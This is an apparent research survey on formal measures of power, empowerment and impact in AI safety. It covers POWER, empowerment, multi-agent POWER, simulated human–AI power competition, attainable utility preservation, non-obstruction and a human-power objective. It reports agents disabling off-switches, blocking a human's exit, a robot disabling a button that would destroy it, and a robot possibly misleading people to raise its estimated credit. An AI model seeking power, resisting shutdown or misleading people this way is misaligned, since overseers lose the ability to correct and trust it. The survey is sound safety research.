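$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big]$$

The average runs over reward functions *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, so only future rewards count. The fraction in front scales the result to between 0 and 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the list for the corridor of four rooms contains two goals, being in room A and being in room D, and the discount factor γ is still 0.9. The door between C and D then locks.

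| Robot | Change in POWER, equal weights | Change in POWER, 60% weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| In C, no key | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| In C, with a key | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| In D, no key | −0.405 | −0.486 |

All three robots now have scores in the same units, so we can say that the keyless robot in C lost ten times as much from the lock as the robot with the key. But the comparison between the keyless robots in C and D depends on the weights. With equal weights, the lock harmed the robot in C more, and with slightly more weight on room A, it harmed the robot in D more.

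Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, raised this problem after Turner's 2020 talk. Averaging over goals requires a measure, which is a rule for how much each goal counts, and Habryka suspected that the usual picture of power appears only under particular measures. If the list consisted of strange goals that are best served by being unable to do anything, an agent would score highest when it was switched off, and locking it in a cell could count as a benefit.

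TurnTrout replied that a world with finitely many states has a neutral choice of distribution over goals. One can use the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible about the goals, or draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Neither requires much information about which goals are reasonable. TurnTrout did not know what the neutral choice would be for utility functions in general, of which there are infinitely many, and pointed out that the theorems covered only finite MDPs.

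The reply works once the states are fixed, but someone has to decide what counts as a separate state. Suppose two agents are each in a hall and can stay there or enter one other room, a library for A and a garden for B. If each place has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the best of *n* places is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. Locking both rooms reduces this value from 2/3 to 1/2 for each agent, a loss of about 0.17. Now suppose the modeller describes the garden as three states, one for each bench. B then starts with four options worth 4/5 and loses 0.3, so B's loss seems nearly twice as large as A's. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether anyone cares which bench they sit on, and a neutral distribution contains no information about that.

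The later paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relies less on a single weighting. As in the earlier argument about the fork, it rearranges a goal's scores among the outcomes and checks which option is better under most of the rearrangements. In a simple version of the video game Pac-Man, the character can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death gets the top score in two of them, and survival is better in the other four. The same two-to-one ratio holds for any three different scores, so even if a goal favours death, most of its rearrangements favour survival.

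This partly answers Habryka, because the conclusion no longer depends on one chosen distribution over goals. But it still treats rearrangements of a goal as equally important, and the count depends on how many outcomes the model distinguishes. Counting how many goals favour an option also doesn't measure how much ability an agent loses when the option disappears, so it can't rank the losses of two agents.

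Averaging over goals can also understate a specialist's loss. A commenter on Harris's post asked why one should average over goals, since a machine built only to make paperclips might be hopeless at everything else and still be powerful in the ordinary sense. Suppose the list contains 100 goals. A specialist can achieve one of them with certainty and none of the others, so its average chance of success is 0.01. A generalist has a 0.8 chance of achieving each. If an event destroys the specialist's one ability and lowers all the generalist's chances to 0.75, the specialist's average falls by 0.01 and the generalist's by 0.05. By this measure, the event is five times worse for the generalist, even though the specialist has lost everything it could do.

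Harris replied that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would probably first gather resources useful for many goals and then spend them on paperclips, so its POWER would rise before it fell. That seems right for a machine with broad abilities and a narrow goal, but it doesn't address the commenter's case, a machine whose abilities are also narrow.

An agent's POWER also depends on its patience. In Harris's mazes, where an agent can walk to its favourite cell and stay there, a patient agent scores higher than an impatient one in the same cell. Harris says that absolute POWER always increases with an agent's planning horizon, but this isn't true in every world. If agents can choose among many rooms next turn but must then spend the rest of time in one particular cellar, an impatient agent scores higher than a patient one because the cellar hardly matters to it. A difference in POWER between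 two agents may therefore come from how much they care about the future and not from what they can do.

### Counting influence in bits

Another approach leaves out goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, which measures how much an agent's actions control what it later observes. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) present it as a universal measure that gives comparable values even for agents with completely different bodies. The same formula applies to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

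In mathematical terms, empowerment is the capacity of a communication channel that runs from the agent's actions *A* to its later sensor readings *S*:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that the readings reveal about the actions, calculated using the action probabilities that make it largest. If every action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different readings the agent can produce. In a maze of 100 cells, Salge and colleagues report values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits for an agent planning five moves ahead, which correspond to about 11 reachable cells in the most cramped position and 46 in the most open one.

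A bit is the same unit for every agent, so there is no arbitrary multiplier to choose. But an agent's empowerment in bits depends on its actuators (the parts it acts with) and its sensors. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent can't sense the box, every position has the same empowerment. If it can, empowerment is higher near the box because the agent can tell apart more of the results of its actions, even though sensing the box doesn't let it bring about any more states of the world. If the box is fixed in place, sensing it makes no difference.

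The effect can reverse the sign of an impact. Suppose the robots in room C plan two moves ahead, and the key can open the locked door but not lock it again. Before the door locks, each robot can end up in any of the four rooms, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

| Robot in room C | Before the lock | After the lock | Impact in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 2 | 1.58 | −0.42 |
| Key, senses only its room | 2 | 2 | 0 |
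| Key, senses its room and the door | 2 | 2.58 | +0.58 |

The robot in the last row can end in A, B or C with the door locked, or in B, C or D with the door open. Locking the door increases its empowerment because it can now reach six distinct results instead of four. This is true even though the robot needs an extra turn to reach room D, since a bit of influence over the door counts as much as a bit of influence over anything else.

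*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A person has three turns and might hold any of four goals. A robot can let the person either operate a board of seven switches or move towards their goals. If the person operates the board, they can flip one of the seven switches or none on each turn, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If they move towards their goals, they can reach one of the four on any of the three turns, or reach none, so there are 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore gives the person the switches, although they can then achieve none of their goals.

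Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide some evidence on whether this matters in less contrived settings. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score derived from how well a person could attain each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. They had excluded useless switches by making every outcome a possible goal, so the rankings might agree less in a world full of things nobody cares about. The goal-based score also depends on which goals are listed.

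Empowerment can also fail to reflect differences in skill. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of an agent's body and its connection to the world, regardless of the program controlling the body. Two robots with identical bodies in the same place have the same empowerment, even if one plans well and the other moves at random. An event that only made one robot a worse planner would have zero impact measured in bits of empowerment.

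At the other extreme, an agent that can reach every cell of the maze within its planning horizon has an empowerment of log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, wherever it stands. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful and all-knowing agent finds no position better than any other. Moving such an agent from one end of the maze to the other has no impact on it, as with the omnipotent agent that Turner imagined.

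### When other players matter

So far, each agent's score has depended only on its own situation, but when two agents share a world, each one's prospects also depend on what the other does. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent version of empowerment doesn't extend directly to this case, and the same is true of POWER.

Jacob Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), a project that Turner mentored, proposed an extension. Imagine a team working on a report, where each member has their own idea of how it should turn out. If colleagues carry out every request, a member can get almost exactly the report they want. If colleagues sabotage every request, the member can get very little. Stavrianos therefore takes the other players' strategies as given and defines a player's POWER as the best expected payoff available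 in response to them:

$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

Here *tᵢ* is a goal player *i* might have, *aᵢ* is an action, and σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. The function *fᵢ* gives the expected payoff, and the average is over the player's possible goals.

Turner first considered defining power as what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts, but decided this wasn't quite right. That definition ignores how the opponent actually plays, so it would give a chess player the same power against a beginner as against a grandmaster.

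Stavrianos's main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same number *c*. The players' total POWER is then at least *c*:

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma)\;\ge\;\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}_i]=c$$

The inequality holds because a player's best response is worth at least as much as the strategy the player is using. The two sides are equal exactly when every player, whatever their goal, is already playing a best response, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Away from equilibrium, the total counts some payoff twice. For example, when two beginners play chess, each could win by playing well against the other's mistakes, so the total counts a win for both players even though only one can win.

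Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher gains a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The mismatcher's payoff is the negative of the matcher's, so *c* is 0.

| Matcher's strategy | Mismatcher's strategy | Matcher's POWER | Mismatcher's POWER | Total POWER | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 and −1 |
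| Always heads | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

If both players always play heads, the matcher can win every round by continuing to do so, and the mismatcher could win every round by switching to tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 1. Suppose the mismatcher then learns to choose evenly at random. The mismatcher's expected payoff rises from −1 to 0, but their POWER stays at 1 because it depends only on the matcher's strategy, which is still to always play heads. The matcher's POWER falls from 1 to 0 because every strategy has an expected payoff of 0 against a random opponent.

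A player's POWER therefore doesn't rise when that player becomes more skilled. Measured by the change in POWER, the lessons would have no impact on the student but would lower the opponent's POWER by a full point. If the matcher then learned to play at random too, the mismatcher's POWER would fall from 1 to 0 while their expected payoff stayed the same. Stavrianos made the same point in the comments, writing that better actions leave a player's own POWER unchanged and reduce that of opponents.

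A commenter found it troubling that the players have more total POWER the worse they all play, and suggested measuring "useful power" as each player's share of the total. Turner thought that holding the total constant would be misleading. He argued that intuitions about power are wrong here, and that the formal result reflects how better play leaves opponents fewer mistakes to exploit. Both positions make sense if we separate POWER from expected payoff. Multi-agent POWER measures the opportunity that others leave open to a player, and expected payoff shows how much of that opportunity the player takes. Lessons change the student's expected payoff and the opponent's POWER.

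The theorem also requires the common scale that was missing at the start. If we multiply the mismatcher's payoffs by 100, both players' preferences and the equilibrium stay the same, but the payoffs now add up to 99 or −99 depending on who wins. The game is no longer constant-sum, so the theorem doesn't apply. One player's loss of POWER exactly offsets the other's gain only if someone has decided that a point is worth the same to both.

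Stavrianos, under the forum name midco, also defined a quantity called IMPACT, the amount by which a player's action changes the expected value of some outcome. In a game where everyone flips a fair coin and the reward is the number of heads, each coin raises or lowers the expected reward by half a point. If instead everyone calls out the result of a referee's coin, the referee's coin has all the impact and the players have none. IMPACT puts players on a common scale by measuring their effects on a single outcome, but it doesn't measure how much that outcome affects them. Stavrianos conjectured that IMPACT amounts to change in POWER but did not state the link precisely.

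### Experiments with a human and a faster learner

Stavrianos's result suggests that as agents get better at using their opportunities, POWER becomes scarcer and they have more reason to compete for it. Researchers at Gladstone AI tested a related idea by simulating two agents of unequal capability. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) describes the largest of these simulations. Agent H represents a human and agent A represents a powerful AI. The researchers assume that A learns so fast that the human seems to stand still.

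The training has three steps:

1. The researchers give the human many random reward functions and find the best plan for each, while the AI moves at random.
2. They freeze those plans and find the AI's best plans against them, again for many random reward functions.
3. They calculate each agent's POWER from every pair of starting positions, with both agents following the plans they have learned.

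This order also avoids ambiguous scores. If both agents learned at once, the natural score for each would be its value at a Nash equilibrium, but many games have several equilibria with different values.

The agents move through a maze with 31 open cells, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 pairs of positions. Their goals are statistically unrelated. The researchers calculated the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's across all these pairs. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They ran the experiment with short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99), and repeated it with the agents barred from occupying the same cell.

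| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four versions, a result the researchers call instrumental misalignment by default. In one comparison between short-sighted agents that could share a cell, the human stayed in the same place. The human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, so the human was slightly worse off when the AI had more ways to move.

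The ban on sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents get in each other's way when they are side by side, which lowers the POWER of both. They therefore share an interest in keeping apart, and the correlation becomes less negative. Far-sighted agents have more to gain from obstruction. The AI's POWER was highest, and the human's much lower, when the human was in a dead-end passage and the AI was two steps from being able to block the exit. Blocking it would limit the AI's own movement somewhat, but the option to do so was valuable to it. This pattern appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

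A correlation is a sensible statistic for agents without a common scale, because multiplying one agent's scores by a positive number doesn't change it. For the same reason, it can't show which agent a change affects more. The POWER scores don't settle this either. Both agents draw their rewards from the same range, but their scores are defined differently. The AI's score is the value of the best plans against this human. The human's score measures a bounded ability, the value of plans that suited a world where the AI moved at random. Part of any difference between the scores therefore comes from the definitions.

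The results also depend on how the researchers assigned goals. Each reward depends on where both agents are, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. Harris and simonsdsuo explain in a note that this is how the agents affect each other when they can pass through one another. If each agent cared only about its own position, the AI's movements couldn't change the human's POWER in that version, and the correlation would be zero. The negative results in the left-hand column therefore depend on the human having goals that involve the AI's position. The blocked passage is stronger evidence of competition, because a human who cared only about reaching a particular cell would still be trapped.

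An earlier experiment in the series used a three-by-three grid to test how shared goals affect the correlation between two agents' POWER. With unrelated goals, the correlation was about −0.5. It rose to zero only when the correlation between the agents' rewards was about 0.2, and to 1 when their rewards were identical. The 0.2 threshold applies to one small grid and one way of mixing shared and unrelated goals.

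Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. The experiments also never vary the gap in capability between the two agents. The AI always learns its best plans against a frozen human, and the changes in γ make both agents more patient at once. Finding out how an AI's growing skill affects the people around it would require training a series of AIs, from poor planners to perfect ones, against the same human. Gladstone AI released its code, called POWERplay, so other researchers could run their own experiments.

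## Using a machine's own ability as a stand-in for human ability

In the Gladstone AI mazes, the researchers calculated a separate score for the human. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has no such score and penalises changes in the machine's attainable utility (AU), although people care about their own. Heitzig and Potham make the same point about earlier impact measures, which record what an action rules out from the agent's perspective and don't measure what people can do.

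The substitution makes the designer's job much easier, because the designer doesn't have to describe people, their goals or the plans they would think of. Turner explained in a comment that one can watch how the agent's attainable utilities change "without locating a human in the environment". But the designer has to assume that anything that badly damages people's abilities will also change the machine's.

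### Two reasons for the assumption

One reason to accept this stand-in is that machines and people share an environment and use many of the same things. A factory fire, for example, sets back both the robot's projects and the owner's. On this view, the machine's ability and people's ability decrease together, much as a single agent's abilities to achieve different goals do.

Turner's other reason is the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that the best plans for unaligned goals tend to cause catastrophes because they involve gaining power. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, a 2020 post, Turner calls a goal aligned if its best plans do what people want, where a "best plan" must stay best as the agent cares more about the future. A machine that makes paperclips could cause a catastrophe without any hostility, because energy, land and freedom from interference help with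 almost any goal, and what the machine takes is no longer available to others.

Turner allowed for exceptions to the conjecture. If the only best plan for a goal is to do nothing, the goal is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" goal that rewards hurting people leads to catastrophe whether or not power is useful. A reader pointed out that the conjecture's wording is ambiguous. It could mean that most unaligned goals lead to catastrophe, or only that when a goal leads to catastrophe, power-seeking is the reason. AUP depends only on the second claim.

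Turner inferred from that claim that if catastrophes come from power-seeking, an agent with no incentive to seek power has no incentive to cause one. This inference is weaker than it looks because the conjecture describes the best plans of agents that nobody restrains. An agent penalized for gaining power chooses the best of the remaining plans, which the conjecture doesn't cover. Even if 99 out of 100 catastrophic plans depend on gaining power, the agent may choose the one that doesn't.

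Victoria Krakovna, who was not convinced of the conjecture, described a plan of that kind. An AI in a biology laboratory earns reward by designing new viruses, and one of them escapes and kills most people. The pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, so a penalty on gains in its ability to earn reward would not apply, though it would if the AI read a biology textbook. She noted that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all be disastrous without anyone taking over the world.

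Turner's two reasons also predict opposite changes in the machine's AU. It falls along with people's AU if both depend on the same factory, but rises as theirs falls if they compete for power, as in the Gladstone AI mazes. The 2019 penalty counts changes in both directions, so either reason can support it. The 2020 revision counts only gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, so it depends on the second reason.

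### When the machine has a key

The corridor of four rooms shows how the first reason weakens as the machine becomes more capable. Suppose a person in room A wants to get to room D. A robot in room B has the same goal, and it can spend a turn locking the door between A and B. Its only auxiliary goal is to be in room A. With a discount factor of 0.9, the unscaled penalties are as follows:

| Robot | Penalty using the auxiliary goal | Penalty using the robot's own goal | Person's loss of AU |
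|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 8.1 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Key that takes one turn to use | 0.81 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Can pass through walls | 0 | 0 | 7.29 |

The person is equally trapped in every case, but the auxiliary penalty falls by nine tenths when the robot has a key and disappears when the robot can pass through walls. For the robot with the key, the penalty for trapping the person is 0.81, the same as for walking from B to C. The designer can't fix this by making the penalty heavier, because that would discourage the harmless step just as much.

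### When people run out of air

Machines and people differ in their needs as well as their capabilities, and both differences matter. Suppose a machine runs a chemical plant and could switch to a process that uses up all the breathable air. People would lose almost everything they could have achieved. But the machine doesn't breathe, so the switch need not reduce its ability to achieve its auxiliary goal, which is to be running in a year's time.

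Whether the machine's attainable utility (AU) changes depends on what people would otherwise have done to it. Suppose people who can switch the machine off have a 0.2 chance of doing so within the year. If the machine needs people for repairs, it has a 0.2 chance of breaking down without them.

| Machine | AU if it does nothing | AU if it uses up the air | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can switch it off, and it needs no repairs | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
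| People can't switch it off, but it needs repairs | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| People can switch it off, and it needs repairs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| People can't switch it off, and it needs no repairs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A penalty on changes in either direction applies to the first two machines. A penalty on gains alone applies only to the first, and a penalty on losses alone applies only to the second. None of these penalties applies to the other two machines. The third isn't penalized because its two effects happen to cancel. The fourth isn't penalized because nothing people do affects it. This is more worrying, since a machine much stronger than people could well be in that position. The proxy therefore works best while people can still influence the machine, and it may stop working once they can't.

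The 2020 revision behaves in much the same way if the machine has to be running to achieve its own goal. It would also penalise the machine for any advantage the new process brought, such as cheaper production, but that part of the penalty would be the same if the process were harmless.

Random auxiliary goals do better in principle, because they give different scores to states with air and states without it. But the more states the machine can reach, the less losing the air changes its average AU. Suppose a patient machine can reach and stay in any of *n* states, and half of them have breathable air. The best of *n* random scores between 0 and 1 averages *n*/(*n* + 1). If the machine can reach 10 states, losing half of them reduces its average AU from about 0.91 to 0.83. If it can reach 2,000, losing half reduces it only from 0.9995 to 0.9990. A designer could add "keep the air breathable"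 to the list of goals, but AUP was meant to work without designers having to list each harm.

The opposite error occurs when the machine's AU changes and people lose nothing. A rover on an uninhabited moon might drain half its battery, or work out how to mend its own wheels. The 2019 penalty applies to both, and the 2020 revision applies to the repair skill if it helps with the rover's task. Turner accepted a drawback of this sort. An agent that avoids gaining power can't, for example, take control of events to stop a more dangerous AI, even if people would want it to. These unneeded penalties mostly make the machine less useful, but they also affect safety, because a designer who lowers the penalty to let the rover work also lowers it for the rover's other actions.

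### The gridworld experiments

In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues tested whether AUP prevents side effects in five small grids, where an agent could move in four directions or wait. In four of the grids, the agent earned one point for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earned the point for rescuing a vase. The researchers deducted two points from its final score for a particular side effect, without telling the agent. The AUP agents used 30 random auxiliary goals, which they learned over 6,000 practice episodes.

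The experiment compared seven agents. One had no penalty, and five used versions of AUP. The other used relative reachability, Krakovna's measure, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

| Level | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth | No penalty |
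| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | All except full AUP and the version that compares with never having acted |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger | Relative reachability, and AUP compared with never having acted |
| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | AUP compared with the starting state |

Full AUP, which looked nine steps ahead, achieved the best possible outcome in all five levels. The failures of the other versions show why AUP compares each action with waiting at that moment. If an agent compares the world with its starting state, it treats the pallet's ordinary movement as a change to prevent. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, it incurs a penalty for the rescued vase on every later turn, so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the conveyor belt to be broken. A version of AUP that penalized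 only losses failed only the off-switch level, because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce the agent's abilities.

The Damage level comes closest to testing whether AUP protects people, but the person in the grid has no goals and no AU, so the experiment can't show whether the machine's ability tracks a human's. When the agent touches the person, the person disappears from the grid. Every arrangement that includes the person then becomes unreachable, which changes the agent's AU for the random goals. AUP would protect a vase that slid back and forth in the same way.

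### The SafeLife experiments

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to a much larger environment called SafeLife, a video game that is based on Conway's Game of Life and has billions of possible states. The agent earns reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted.

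Learning thousands of separate abilities would have taken too long in such a world, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal:

1. The agent explores at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers use what it sees to train a network that compresses each view into one number.
2. That number becomes the auxiliary reward, and the agent spends a million steps learning how well it can achieve it.
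3. The agent then trains on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing its ability to earn the auxiliary reward. The researchers gradually increase the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

They compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
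| Build patterns, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The researchers did not choose the auxiliary goal for any connection to green cells, so the reductions are good evidence that abilities to achieve different goals are linked in this world. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder at once, so the damage would reduce the agent's ability to achieve almost any one of them. They also tried a simpler penalty for changing cells from their starting state. The agent with this penalty earned less reward than the AUP agent in all four tasks, and when yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing. In two of the three tasks without those cells, however, it had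 fewer side effects than the AUP agent.

The results depended on the auxiliary reward and the weight of the penalty. When the researchers used a random formula instead of the trained network to produce the auxiliary reward, side effects fell by about half in the task with yellow cells but only slightly, if at all, in the others. When they raised the final weight of the penalty well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. They tested agents on the same levels they had trained on in all but one set of trials. In that set, every episode used a new level, and AUP still reduced side effects.

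These experiments provide little evidence about machines much stronger than people. Turner and colleagues state that they neither assume nor model another agent, so the experiments include no human ability to compare with the machine's. The SafeLife agent was also weak. It could create and destroy single cells, but restoring a broken pattern was hard for it. Turner and colleagues also prove that AUP only lightly penalises actions that are easy to reverse. With the discount factor of 0.996 from the gridworlds, an agent that could rebuild any pattern in ten turns would lose at most 3.9 percent of its AU by destroying one, and it might never have a reason to rebuild it.

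### Giving up the auxiliary goals

Turner switched to the agent's own goal in 2020 because a superintelligent agent might get around an impact measure based on auxiliary goals. It could, for example, build a device that limited its actions whenever it pursued an auxiliary goal. Its measured attainable utility for that goal would then stay constant while it gained as much power as it liked. If the agent did the same with its own goal, it would become worse at achieving that goal.

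Krakovna objected, in a comment on the end of Turner's sequence, that switching from random goals to the agent's own goal gave up protection against side effects. Random goals have a decent chance of covering the outcomes people care about, but the agent's own goal usually doesn't, since an agent with the right goal would need no impact measure. She argued that the revised penalty cannot prevent side effects even in principle. The corridor example supports her argument, because the penalty based on the robot's own goal was zero even for the robot without a key. She also thought it misleading to present the SafeLife results in a sequence that ended by recommending a different penalty, which Turner had tested only in the off-switch gridworld.

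Rohin Shah started from the definition of impact on people as change in their attainable utility (AU). Under that definition, preventing a catastrophe requires penalizing the machine for changing people's AU. Because the machine's goal differs from theirs, Shah asked why limiting its pursuit of that goal should preserve people's ability to pursue their own. He suggested that the link might be the machine's overall power. If a penalty based on the machine's own goal kept that power low, people could carry on much as they would have without the machine. He doubted that the penalty would do this unless it was so heavy that the machine did nothing.

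Turner agreed that the machine must preserve people's ability to get what they want, not just its own, but thought that penalising power would achieve this. In Turner's view, a sufficiently intelligent machine would know that breaking vases gets it into trouble, and would avoid breaking them while people had power over it. The greater danger was that the machine would take that power from them. Turner argued that preventing both power-seeking and side effects requires preventing power-seeking, so it made sense to start there.

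Turner saw SafeLife as a different kind of problem. A person can affect the level only through the agent, so when the agent preserves its own abilities, it also preserves the person's. Turner considered penalties based on the agent's own goal unsuitable for such problems, and called where the boundary lies a great question. Krakovna replied that if she cared only about green patterns and the agent destroyed them all, it would be little comfort that the agent had not sought power.

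The bridging assumption is most clearly justified when the machine is an interface through which a person acts. If a surgeon can operate only through a robotic arm, damage to the arm's abilities also damages the surgeon's. But the surgeon also needs air, sleep and transport, which the arm doesn't. Most of what people can do doesn't depend on any one machine, so for most harms the assumption still depends on the conjecture about power.

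Shah also questioned whether the idea of pursuing a goal without gaining power was clear enough to apply. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours or find better steel. Turner thought these were good questions but still believed the instruction expressed a real concept.

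### Non-obstruction

The alternative is to measure human ability directly. Turner did this in the November 2020 test of whether turning on an AI leaves people less able to achieve their goals, a standard called non-obstruction. If pol(*P*) is the plan a person would follow for goal *P*, and *V_P* is how well that plan would work, an AI meets the standard for a range of goals *S* if

$$V_P\big(\text{pol}(P)\mid\text{AI on}\big)\ \ge\ V_P\big(\text{pol}(P)\mid\text{AI off}\big)\quad\text{for every }P\text{ in }S$$

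Turner illustrates this with a small game. With the AI off, the person can have donuts or dogs. With the AI on, the AI chooses between donuts, dogs and pancakes, and the person has no further say. If the AI always picks pancakes, it helps someone who likes pancakes best but obstructs someone who wants a dog. Any other fixed choice would also obstruct some goal. The AI can avoid this only if the person's choice still affects the result, for example if it asks what they want and provides it. Turner concludes that people benefit from an AI they can correct because it leaves them able to pursue many different goals.

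Impact measured by human ability still depends on how capable the people are. Turner remarked that if people were far more intelligent than a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, turning it on might barely affect them. If someone could achieve almost nothing without the AI, there is almost nothing for the AI to obstruct, so it would meet the standard even if it left them as powerless as before.

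Comparing the AI with a switched-off AI also causes a problem. If another AI is about to destroy everyone anyway, an AI that does so first obstructs nobody. Turner suggested comparing what people could achieve within a limited time, such as a month. A commenter objected that strict non-obstruction would forbid useful advice, because the AI could not share information that would greatly help people with one goal but slightly hinder them with another. Turner replied that non-obstruction was a way to understand what people want from AI, not a rule to build into it.

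*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) later treated the idea more formally. It analyses non-obstruction alongside a property called shutdown instructability, and proves that shutdown instructability ensures appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

### Adding up human power

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham replace the test with a quantity for an AI to increase. Their robot doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It calculates the power *W_h* of each person *h* from their chance *V_h*(*g*) of achieving each possible goal *g*, as in the example of the labelled buttons, and then combines everyone's power into a reward *U* for itself:

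$$W_h=\log_2\sum_g V_h(g)^{\zeta},\qquad U=-\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}\Big)^{\eta}$$

A value of ζ above 1 gives more weight to goals that people can achieve reliably, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 2. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality between people, and η, which must be above 1, makes it less likely to trade power in one period for power in another.

For example, suppose two people can each choose with certainty between two goals, so each has one bit of power. With ξ = 1, the sum in brackets is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's choice and gives the other a million options, the sum becomes 1 + 0.000001. This lowers the robot's reward, even though total power rises from 2 bits to about 20. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 so that no gain to another person can make up for the loss of someone's last binary choice.

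That protection fails when two other people benefit. If three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option and gives the others five each, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the robot prefers this outcome. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone starts with one bit, gains to *k* other people can never outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect each person against the combined gains of eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. The robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

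Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small gridworld, where a locked door separated a person from a green square the person wanted to reach. The robot didn't know the person's goal, and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help even when the robot doesn't know what the person wants. But the grid had only one person, so the experiment didn't test the rule for dividing power between people.

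Many of the other results come from analysis of simple models. The robot limits the number of options it offers because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably people choose well. This is roughly six when β and ζ are both 2. The robot also asks people to confirm their orders. In the 2026 model, it waits for one confirmation before obeying if people make mistakes 10 percent of the time and are fairly patient.

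Some of the other predictions would worry the designers of AUP. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It leaves a pause button working unless it expects people to press it too often or believes its help is too valuable to interrupt. It may also gain more power than it gives to people, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham's objective counts effects on people that AUP can miss but, unlike AUP, does not separately penalise the machine for gaining power.

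The approach also relies on the machine having an accurate model of the world. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot might develop convenient but inaccurate beliefs about what people can do, and so credit itself with giving them power they don't have. In some situations, it could increase people's estimated power by misleading them about one another's behaviour. They call for independent attempts to break the approach, and for tests with real people in large environments.

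### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's power can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The two simulated people walked towards goals that moved whenever they reached them, and boxes could block their way. The assistant was trained either to increase the user's empowerment, measured by how much the user's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later, or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Its reward did not include the bystander.

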